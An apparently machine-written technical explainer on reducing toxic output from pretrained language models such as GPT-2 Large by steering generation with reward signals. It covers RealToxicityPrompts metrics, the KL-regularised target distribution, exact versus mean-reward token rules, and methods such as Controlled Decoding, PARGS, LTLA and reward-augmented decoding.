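# Steering pretrained language models with reward signals to limit harmful output

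## Steering at generation time instead of retraining

A pretrained language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given piece of text continues. Some of the text it learned from was insulting, hateful or otherwise harmful, so some of its continuations are too. Developers can respond by training the model further. They can also leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text, an approach called inference-time alignment, decoding-time control or steering. A second program, the scorer, gives candidate text a number for how acceptable it is, and this number, the reward, influences which text is produced. The model being steered is called the base model, and its weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen.

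### From logits to text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A sampling program draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position.

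Token-by-token steering makes small additions to logits before the softmax, which moves probability from some tokens to others without changing the model's weights. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the second logit would change the probabilities to 47%, 47% and 6%.

Few systems sample from the whole vocabulary, because thousands of unlikely tokens together add up to a real chance of nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, often 0.9. Temperature is a constant that every logit is divided by before the softmax, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the most probable tokens. A temperature of 0.5 would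 raise the leading token's probability in the example from 67% to 87%.

Top-k and nucleus sampling settings affect the toxicity of generated text only slightly. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 story prompts and 5,000 highly toxic ones. On the story prompts, toxicity did not rise with the nucleus threshold until p reached 0.9, which suggests that the toxic tokens were unlikely ones. On the toxic prompts, they were among the most likely tokens, so truncation could not remove them. Moving k between 10 and 40 changed average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.01 for the story prompts and 0.02 for the toxic ones. Larger reductions need some signal about what the text contains.

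### GPT-2 Large

GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters (weights). OpenAI released it in August 2019, after a 124-million version in February and a 355-million version in May, and held back the largest, at 1,558 million, while partners studied possible misuse. The model only continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) note in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* that the pretrained models they tested, including GPT-2 Large, had no safety alignment and were therefore more likely to produce toxic language after provoking inputs.

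It is a tiny model by current standards, but it is now useful for comparison because researchers tried most steering methods on it first. Saglam and Kalogerias still included it in 2026 so that readers could compare the results with earlier work.

### What RealToxicityPrompts found in 2020

Much of that earlier work shares one dataset. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* to test how readily pretrained models produce toxic text, including after prompts that look innocent. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a large collection of English pages that Reddit users had linked to, built as an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus. They scored each sentence for toxicity and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then split each sampled sentence in half, into a prompt and its natural continuation, and scored the halves separately. The final set holds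 77,272 non-toxic prompts and 21,744 toxic ones, averaging about twelve tokens.

The scores came from the Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector from Google and its Jigsaw unit. It defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it may well drive people out of a conversation. A neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which can be interpreted as the probability that the text is toxic. The usual cut-off is 0.5. The researchers' own judgements matched the scores on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 GPT-2 outputs, and they warned that such detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups. Perspective's definition also excludes harmful text that is polite, such as a courteously worded recipe for a poison.

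For each prompt, the team sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The rates for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 were similar, at 87% and 50%. Even without a prompt, the most toxic of 100 GPT-2 samples scored 0.65 on average. A likely explanation is that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored as toxic, and at least 40,000 had appeared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined.

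The 48% figure counts a prompt as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. The "non-toxic" prompts are also not a random sample of what people type. Half the source sentences scored 0.5 or higher, but only about 22,000 prompts did, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are harmless openings of toxic sentences.

Crude remedies helped little. For example, setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero reduced the share for non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. About 1,200 prompts led every unmodified model in the study to produce a continuation with a toxicity score of about 0.9. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others just ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". The dataset marks them as "challenging", and later papers use them as a harder test.

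### How papers score a steered model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced the standard baseline for GPT-2 Large in *DExperts* by running the model on 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, again with 25 continuations each. They and most later researchers report four measures.

- *Average maximum toxicity* takes the highest toxicity score among the continuations of one prompt and averages it over all prompts. GPT-2 Large scored 0.527.
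- *Toxic rate* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. GPT-2 Large scored 0.520.
- *Perplexity* stands in for fluency. A reference model, usually a larger one, assigns a probability $q$ to each of the $T$ tokens in a continuation, and perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$. A value of 25 means that the reference model was on average as uncertain as if it faced 25 equally likely tokens. Lower is more fluent, and GPT-2 Large scored 25.45.
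- *Distinct-n* counts the different runs of n words in the continuations and divides by the length of the text. GPT-2 Large scored 0.58 for single words and 0.85 for both pairs and triples. The measure catches a steered model that avoids toxicity by repeating one bland phrase, which could earn an excellent perplexity.

Both toxicity measures look at the worst case, so they depend heavily on the number of continuations. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a toxic rate of 0.52 over 25 tries would correspond to a chance of about 3% per try. (Prompts differ, which makes the true average somewhat higher.)

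For this reason, figures are best compared within one experiment, not across papers. Plug-and-play language models (PPLM) are an early method that adjusts a model's internal activations with the help of a toxicity classifier. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had a toxic rate of 0.17 in Gehman and colleagues' experiment and 0.518 in Liu and colleagues'. The first team sampled 10 continuations per prompt and the second 25, and they used different base models and classifiers. Perplexity also varies widely between papers. Saglam and Kalogerias report 4.13 for the same unsteered GPT-2 Large that scored 25.45 above, because they used different prompts and a sampling temperature of 0.1.

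### What still needs training

"Without retraining" means that the base model's weights do not change, though these methods usually still depend on some other trained component. Saglam and Kalogerias tabulate 14 detoxification methods, of which 11 leave the base model unchanged. They list 8 of those 11 as needing a learned auxiliary part, such as a reward model, a classifier or a second language model. Nine would be a fairer count, because the table lists PPLM as needing no such part even though its gradients come from a trained classifier. Their own method involves no training, but it queries a toxicity scorer that others have trained, such as Perspective.

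The auxiliary models can require little data and compute. Liu and colleagues steer with two language models, one fine-tuned on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments, and add the difference between their logits to the base model's logits. Using around 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU, they reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity to roughly the level of the strongest earlier method they tested. More data reduced it further.

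### Where a reward can act

The most direct place to steer is the choice of the next token. At each step, the scorer assigns a reward to the text with each candidate token appended. The sampling program multiplies each reward by the steering strength, β, and adds the product to that token's logit before the softmax. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) does this for the top-k candidates. The scorer has to rate unfinished text, which is harder than rating a complete answer because half a sentence may give little hint of how it will end.

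Best-of-N avoids that difficulty by scoring whole responses. The base model generates N responses, the scorer rates them all, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. This needs no access to logits, but it multiplies the generation work by N, and the user sees nothing until the candidates are finished. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise in which the program picks the best of several short blocks, continues from there and picks again.

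A reward can also be used to change the model's input. The model turns each prompt token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias add random noise to the prompt's embeddings, have the model complete each noisy version, score the completions for toxicity and use the scores to estimate which direction lowers it. They shift the embeddings slightly in that direction and repeat until the completion scores below 0.5. On the challenging prompts, GPT-2 Large needed about three rounds on average, and the toxic rate over three continuations fell from 0.639 to 0.003. This drop somewhat overstates the improvement because Perspective provided the scores for both steering and the final evaluation, although toxicity also fell under a different detector. The shifted embeddings still decoded to the original prompt, word for word.

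*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts a wider family of methods in much the same way, by whether they intervene before, during or after decoding. Many of these methods use hand-written prompts or filters and involve no reward.

### The case for steering, and its price

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that developers may have to repeat expensive retraining for each new application, user population or change in safety requirements. Advocates of steering prefer to keep the safety policy in a separate component, which developers can adjust or replace.

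One such component can serve several models, whereas, as Deng and Raffel observe, training one model to behave does not carry over to another. The evidence for reuse is good. Liu and colleagues applied their pair of GPT-2-based models to a GPT-3 model through an interface that revealed only the 100 most probable tokens, and the toxic rate fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Mudgal and colleagues moved a scorer from one of Google's PaLM 2 models to two others without retraining it, and it performed about as well as best-of-N. These transfers were between closely related models, and Pan and colleagues caution that methods working on logits are often confined to models from the same series. But Deng and Raffel's GPT-2-based scorer also reduced toxicity in Meta's LLaMA models.

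An operator can also immediately change the strength of steering, set by β, or the mixture of rewards, because both are settings in the sampling program. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering towards helpful and harmless replies made the replies longer, so they added a length penalty during generation. This shortened the replies but lost some of the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods they compared would have needed a new training run for each new mixture.

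*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits inference-time methods with "flexible, continual adaptation" to changing objectives, but this holds fully only if the scorer already measures what the new rule forbids. A toxicity scorer is not useful for detecting bad medical advice, so a developer who wants to exclude such advice must find or train another scorer, though probably one far smaller than the model being steered.

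Proponents argue that freezing the weights avoids the damage further training can do to a model's performance on unrelated text, but that damage is not always large. When Gehman and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 further on non-toxic pages, its perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 18.04 to 18.57. Freezing the weights also guarantees the old behaviour only while steering is off. Pan and colleagues tried several training-free methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model that refused 5% of harmless questions by default. A method that discards random parts of a request and checks it again raised the refusal rate to 36%, while one that adjusts internal activations lowered it to under 1%. Neither method is reward steering, but both show how much behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed.

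Steering at generation time takes more computation per token. Xu and colleagues timed GPT-2 Large at 0.043 seconds per token alone, 0.061 with a second language model and 0.330 with the steering method PPLM. Steering also tends to reduce fluency. In Liu and colleagues' test, GeDi, which steers with a smaller language model, cut the toxic rate to 0.217 but raised perplexity from 25 to 60. The outcome depends on the scorer, and harmful text that scores well gets through. Mudgal and colleagues saw alignment methods behave inconsistently on safety and urge "extreme caution" in applying them to it.

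Anyone who runs the model can switch steering off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call safeguards outside the model, such as output filters, trivial to disable for users who have the model. Steering code is a safeguard of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that determined users can also undo safety training. When a company serves a model from its own machines, users can't access the sampling code. But the weights of GPT-2 Large are public, so anyone can download them and sample without steering.

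## What a well-steered model should generate

A steered GPT-2 Large should produce text that scores well on the reward and still reads like GPT-2 Large's writing. The reward measures only the score, so if nothing else counted, the best policy would be to answer every prompt with the single highest-scoring sentence. Most of the theory behind steering therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base model.

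### The target distribution

The price is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model continues prompt $x$ with response $y$, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability under steering. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as steering moves probability onto responses that the base model would rarely write. The goal is to find the distribution that maximises expected reward minus the price:

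$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

A high steering strength β makes departures from the base model cheap. Developers use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they adjust a model's weights to earn reward from a scorer trained on human preferences. Steering and retraining can therefore aim at the same target. (Papers disagree on notation. In *EXACT* (2026), which describes a way to personalise text during generation, β multiplies the KL term, so it corresponds to 1/β here.)

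The problem has an exact solution. *EXACT* derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, but it is quicker to write down the answer and check it. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $\beta r = \log(\pi^*/p) + \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ and collecting terms leaves

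$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Any other π falls short of the maximum by exactly $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a paper on generating text with unreliable scorers, cites this identity as a standard fact.

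An ideally steered model multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(β × reward), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 2, the odds of a harmless response with reward 1 over a harmful one with reward 0 increase by a factor of about 7.4. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, which preserves the base model's fluency.

Even a perfect implementation would make harmful responses rarer without eliminating them. If 66% of the base model's responses to a prompt are harmless, the target for β = 2 is harmless 93.5% of the time, and reaching 99% would take a β of about 3.9. If only 1% are harmless, reaching 99% would take a β of about 9.2, so the β that suits ordinary prompts can be far too low for provocative ones.

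### The exact next-token rule

A program that steers token by token has to act before the response is complete, but the target distribution over whole responses, π\*, implies a target for each token. A candidate token's target probability is the total probability under π\* of responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total for responses that begin with the text so far.

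Call the text so far $s$, the candidate token $v$ and whatever follows it $c$. The base model's probability for the whole response is $p(s \mid x)\,p(v \mid x,s)\,p(c \mid x,s,v)$. The factors $p(s \mid x)$ and $Z(x)$ are the same for every candidate, so they cancel in the division. What remains is

$$\pi^*(v \mid x,s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x,s)\;\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(\cdot \mid x,s,v)}\!\left[e^{\beta r(x,\,svc)}\right]$$

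Each token's base probability is multiplied by the average of exp(β × reward) over everything the base model might write next. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive the same rule and credit it to earlier work. It also shows what an ideal scorer for unfinished text would return:

$$Q(v) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{c}\!\left[e^{\beta r(x,\,svc)}\right]$$

If a scorer returned $Q$ for every candidate, the usual method of multiplying the score by β and adding it to the logit would be exact.

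No program can compute this average directly for a model like GPT-2 Large. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of 20 tokens. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the length of the response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives a recursion that obtains the value of a text from the values of all its one-token extensions, but working backwards from the end in this way still requires computing a value for every possible text.

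Sampling is a natural alternative. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the corresponding quantity for a whole prompt by drawing several responses from the base model and averaging exp(β × reward). Doing this during generation would take a lot of computation, because each candidate token needs its own samples. With 20 candidates per step and 25 samples for each, a 20-token text would take about 10,000 extra continuations.

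The estimates can also be badly wrong when β is high. Suppose one continuation in 100 is harmless and β is 10. The true average is about 221, almost all of it from that one continuation, but ten samples will miss it 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1.

Practical methods therefore replace the average with a quantity that takes less compute. Chittepu and colleagues tune their reward to be optimal for whole responses, but because of this substitution they call its use in token-level steering a heuristic.

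### Why the mean reward is not enough

The most obvious shortcut, exponentiating the predicted mean reward of the continuations, gives the wrong result. An example with two candidate tokens and β = 2 shows the error. The reward is 1 for a harmless continuation and 0 for a harmful one.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the continuation is harmless | 0.5 | 0.9 |
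| Mean of exp(2 × reward) | 4.19 | 6.75 |
| exp(2 × mean reward) | 2.72 | 6.05 |
| Probability under the exact rule | 48% | 52% |
| Probability under the mean-reward rule | 40% | 60% |

For token A, the exact multiplier is 0.5 × e² + 0.5 × 1 = 4.19, but the shortcut gives e¹ = 2.72. Multiplying the base probabilities by these multipliers and rescaling gives the last two rows.

The mean of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the mean, and the difference is greatest when outcomes vary a lot. The shortcut therefore undervalues A heavily, because only half of A's continuations are harmless, and undervalues B only a little, because nearly all of B's are.

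A's mean reward of 0.5 assumes that steering stops after this token and the base model finishes the text alone. But steering continues, and at β = 2, exact steering of the later tokens raises the harmless share after A from 50% to 88%, and after B from 90% to 98.5%. A is therefore less dangerous than its mean reward suggests, and the exact rule accounts for this.

In this example, if the program steers the later tokens exactly in both cases, the mean-reward shortcut produces harmless text 94.3% of the time and the exact rule 93.5%. But the shortcut also raises the KL divergence from the base model from 0.218 to 0.247. An exact sampler with β raised to 2.14 would also produce harmless text 94.3% of the time, with a divergence of only 0.235. The shortcut therefore moves the output further from the base model than is necessary for that level of harmlessness.

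Stronger steering makes the discrepancy much larger. At β = 10, the exact rule still chooses A 45% of the time, because 45% of the base model's harmless responses begin with A. The mean-reward rule chooses A less than 3% of the time, so it discards almost half of the acceptable text.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, in some simple settings, guidance by mean reward fails to maximise the reward or to stay close to the base model. Their method, Q♯, trains a scorer to predict the whole distribution of future rewards, which can be used to calculate the exact multiplier for any β. When the reward is always 0 or 1, the distribution reduces to one number, the chance $q$ of earning 1, and the multiplier is $1 - q + q e^{\beta}$. A scorer that predicts 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B can therefore be kept, and only the formula has to change. Rewards on a continuous scale, such as toxicity scores, require the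 full distribution.

Q♯ also changes the training data. A scorer trained only on the base model's text may be inaccurate on the text that steering produces. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the steered model write the beginning of each training example and the base model finish it, then repeat the process with the improved scorer. On grade-school maths problems, their method achieved higher accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than earlier methods, including Controlled Decoding. On an artificial path-finding task, it did about as well as Controlled Decoding. They did not test toxicity, so how much the method would reduce harmful text is unknown.

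### Scorers that have only seen finished text

All of these rules assume that a scorer can tell how an unfinished text is likely to turn out. Ordinary reward models do not learn this. Developers usually train them on pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred, and use the Bradley–Terry model to turn scores into preferences:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

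where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Since only complete responses appear in the formula, nothing in it determines the scores of incomplete ones.

Rashid and colleagues state as a theorem that a reward model can fit the preferences perfectly and still assign any value to unfinished text. In their extreme example, the reward model returns zero until the last token and then returns the correct score. A program using it would sample from the unmodified base model at every step except the last, which is too late to prevent an insult earlier in the text.

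The theorem shows what training permits, but actual networks may behave better. A scorer that has learned to penalise slurs will probably also penalise half a sentence that contains one. Rashid and colleagues tested how well a reward model judges partial text, using 40 pairs of summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut ones, which is no better than chance.

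That evidence is weak because each length had about ten pairs before the researchers removed ties. People also find fragments hard to compare, so some of the disagreement may come from the human judgments.

Rashid and colleagues mainly criticize ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), which scores every prefix with a reward model trained on complete responses. The criticism applies less to Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding, because its training loss covers unfinished text. For their own method, PARGS, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in each training pair at the same point and label the beginning of the preferred response as the better one. With enough data, the difference between two scores then reflects how likely one beginning is to lead to the preferred response.

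The comparison of PARGS and ARGS used a GPT-2 Large further trained to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model scored 100 summaries per method. When both methods always took the highest-scoring token, PARGS averaged 2.06 and ARGS 1.57, with standard errors of about 0.2. PARGS with random sampling reached 2.36. Without steering, the model scored −0.11, so even ARGS's scorer, which was trained on complete text, provided useful guidance. On helpful and harmless dialogue with Llama 2 7B, the two methods tied at −0.97 when they chose tokens in the same way. The practical importance of the theoretical flaw seems to vary by task.

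PARGS does not implement the exact next-token rule either. Rashid and colleagues prove that its token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of two different target distributions, one for texts of the current length and one for texts one token shorter. They accept this mismatch to keep the computation practical.

### Learning to predict the eventual reward

Controlled Decoding trains a scorer specifically to forecast. For any unfinished text, Mudgal and colleagues define its value $V$ as the mean reward that the text would earn if the base model completed it. They then set a separate objective for each step: maximise β times the expected value after the next token, minus the KL divergence for that token alone. (They write λ for β.) The solution is

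$$\pi(v \mid x,s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x,s)\, e^{\beta V(x,\,sv)}$$

This is the mean-reward rule, which gives token A 40% in the example above. It solves the token-by-token objective exactly, but that objective differs from the one for whole responses. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the token-by-token objective as more restrictive.

They train the network that estimates $V$, which they call the prefix scorer, in two ways. In CD-FUDGE, adapted from the earlier method FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses and each one receives a reward. The scorer then learns to predict that final reward from every prefix of the response. The same prefix can lead to endings with different rewards, so minimising the squared error pushes the prediction towards their mean.

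CD-Q instead uses the fact that the value of a text equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains the scorer's predictions to satisfy this equality and to match the actual reward at the end of a response. CD-Q can learn from text that the base model did not write, but it needs that model's next-token probabilities during training.

The first experiment rewarded long replies, because length is easy to measure and clearly shows whether the method worked. The base model was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. For a given KL divergence, token-by-token steering lengthened replies more than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and more than IPO, a variant of DPO.

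Steering was harder when the reward measured how helpful and harmless a reply was, and doing it token by token gave little improvement over the other methods. Even on complete responses, the prefix scorers gave the higher score to the one people preferred in only about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data was responsible.

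#### Choosing blocks instead of tokens

The blockwise variant, which picks among short continuations instead of single tokens, performed much better with the same scorers. Each candidate block has a fixed length, such as 32 tokens, and the prefix scorer rates the text so far plus that block.

In the length experiment, blockwise steering with six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-N with 50 complete responses. It also substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, but not as much as best-of-N. At summarisation, it beat IPO, but best-of-N again did best. A larger PaLM 2 model, rather than human raters, judged the dialogue and summarisation results.

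Longer blocks gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A likely reason is that the values of two candidate tokens often differ by less than the scorer's error, while those of 32-token passages differ more clearly. Users must wait for a whole block before they see any text, but this takes less time than waiting for a complete response.

Steering also worked on a model already retrained with DPO. With eight candidates per block, the DPO model reached about the same balance of quality and divergence as the original model did with 32. With equal numbers of candidates, blockwise steering of the original model produced longer replies for a given divergence than best-of-N applied to the DPO model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, blockwise steering and best-of-N worked about equally well when added to the DPO model with four candidates.

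The token-by-token version of Controlled Decoding did poorly in Rashid and colleagues' test with GPT-2 Large. It raised the average reward for summaries from −0.11 to 0.32, a difference within the margin of error, while their own method, PARGS, reached 2.36. Although Rashid and colleagues were testing a competing method, their result agrees with Mudgal and colleagues' own finding that token-level control brought little benefit outside the length task.

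Another objection, from Rashid's doctoral thesis *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), is that each new base model requires a new prefix scorer trained on that model's responses. Strictly speaking, this is right, because $V$ depends on what the base model would write. But the successful transfers between PaLM 2 models suggest that related models write similarly enough for an old scorer to remain useful.

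### Adding up the continuations with a simpler model

Another approach still averages over all continuations but uses a different model to generate them. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small statistical model to imitate how GPT-2 Large continues a text. They call their method Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA). The small model is simple enough that the average can be calculated exactly, so the only errors come from flaws in its imitation of GPT-2 Large and in the toxicity classifier.

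Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the finished text is non-toxic, and β is 1. Then exp(β × reward) is that probability, and the exact next-token rule multiplies each token's base probability by the chance that the text will turn out non-toxic if the base model continues from there. Bayes' rule gives the same result for sampling text on the condition that it is non-toxic.

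The small model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. A table of transition probabilities $T(z' \mid z)$ gives the chance of moving from state $z$ to state $z'$, and a table of emission probabilities $E(v \mid z')$ gives the chance that state $z'$ produces token $v$. Once the current state is known, the past gives no further information about the future, so histories that lead to the same state can share one calculation.

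The toxicity classifier has to be equally simple. It assigns a factor $w(v)$ to each token and multiplies the factors to obtain the probability that the text is non-toxic. Let $B_m(z)$ be the expected product of the factors for the next $m$ tokens, starting from state $z$. Then $B_0(z) = 1$ and

$$B_m(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z' \mid z)\left[\sum_v E(v \mid z')\,w(v)\right] B_{m-1}(z')$$

With 4,096 states, a typical size in these experiments, each additional position takes about 17 million multiplications. The program can do these once, before generation begins, and store the results. The work grows in proportion to the length of the continuation, whereas the work of listing every continuation would grow exponentially.

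A classifier this simple, which multiplies one factor per token, cannot detect an insult made up entirely of words that are harmless on their own. The HMM's memory is also limited, because with 4,096 states, at most 12 bits of information about the past can affect its predictions.

Ordinary HMMs use even that memory badly. A standard HMM predicted almost the same next words after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". LTLA improves on this by using GPT-2 Large to encode the preceding text. A single trained layer converts GPT-2 Large's internal activations into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states, which the HMM uses to predict the text that follows. This makes "season" and "game" more likely in the coach sentence. GPT-2 Large computes these activations anyway, and one HMM update covers every candidate token, so LTLA does not have to run the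 language model again for each candidate.

For detoxification, Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained the HMM on 10 million continuations that GPT-2 Large had written for training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They then tested the steered model on the same dataset's toxicity task. Their full results table labels average maximum toxicity "avg. max" and the toxic rate "prob.":

| Model | Average maximum toxicity ("avg. max") | Toxic rate ("prob.") | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
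|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| With a standard HMM | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| With LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

LTLA cut the toxic rate by 94% with a modest loss of fluency and almost no loss of diversity. Most of the reduction came from the HMM itself, since the standard version did nearly as well. Better use of the preceding text improved the HMM's predictions of GPT-2 Large's text, especially of the next token, but made little difference to toxicity.

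The drop in toxic rate from 0.254 to 0.015 is a better guide to LTLA's effect than its lead over the older methods in the same table. The table lists a toxic rate of 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.520 in Liu and colleagues' experiment, yet its figures for GeDi and PPLM match theirs. As a result, PPLM appears to double the toxic rate, although it left the rate almost unchanged in the original comparison.

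Generation took 14% longer than with the base model alone. Yidou-Weng and colleagues estimate that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long as the base model. The 14% does not include generating the 10 million training texts or fitting the HMM. But that work does not have to be repeated for a new rule, because the HMM imitates the base model and contains no information about toxicity. An operator can keep the HMM and replace the classifier if the new one has a similarly simple form.

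In longer continuations of 1,000 tokens, with an HMM lookahead of 128 tokens, the method also reduced maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 and barely changed perplexity. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter model that describes images. When it captioned hateful memes, both toxicity measures fell by only about a quarter, and perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56.

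## Steering GPT-2 Large step by step

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) is simple enough to follow through a complete run because it needs only one small scorer and a little arithmetic for each token. The trained scorer is public. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens repeated the experiment in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) and got almost the same toxicity results.

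RAD's scorer predicts an average outcome, so RAD shares the mean-reward rule's bias against tokens that could lead to either good or bad endings. RAD is not designed to compute the exact next-token rule.

### Training the scorer

The scorer starts out as GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter version of the same model. Its last layer normally outputs one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Deng and Raffel replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, and they train the network to predict how toxic a piece of text is.

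The training data are comments from news sites, which Jigsaw released for a 2019 competition called Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification. Crowd workers labelled the comments. According to *civil comments*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, the toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who marked the comment as toxic, so the label is 0.3 if three out of ten did.

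Deng and Raffel count two million comments in the dataset, including two test sets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments and 97,320 in each test set. Most comments are harmless. In the same data, Liu and colleagues found about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had.

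The scorer will have to rate unfinished text, so its training covers unfinished text too. It makes a prediction after every token of a comment, and training minimises the weighted squared difference between these predictions and the label of the whole comment:

$$L = \frac{1}{S_l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(\hat{u}_t - u)^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{l(l+1)}{2}$$

Here $l$ is the number of tokens in the comment, $u$ is its toxicity label, and $\hat{u}_t$ is the prediction after the first $t$ tokens. Dividing by $S_l$ makes the weights add up to one. Later predictions get more weight because the first few words of a comment reveal little about how it will end. For example, the predictions in a four-token comment have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and those in the second half of a 20-token comment have 74% of the total weight.

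Many comments begin with the same words but have different labels. Troshin and colleagues show that the squared error is then smallest when the prediction equals a weighted average of those labels. The scorer is in effect trained to predict the typical toxicity of comments with a given beginning.

This forecast resembles the value that Controlled Decoding estimates, but it averages over human-written comments rather than text that the base model would write. It may therefore be wrong where GPT-2 Large would continue a text differently than a news-site commenter would. But training needs no samples from the base model, so developers can try the same scorer on any model.

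The formula also gives short comments more weight in the average. When a 10-token comment and a 100-token comment share an opening, the short one gets about 92 times as much weight in the forecast for that opening, because $S_l$ is 55 for the short comment and 5,050 for the long one. This may do little harm in the toxicity test, where the continuations are also short.

The Jigsaw data consist of single comments with graded labels, so a squared error is the obvious choice of loss. Rashid and colleagues object that it is less closely connected to the target distribution of RLHF than the Bradley–Terry loss, but the Bradley–Terry loss needs pairs of responses.

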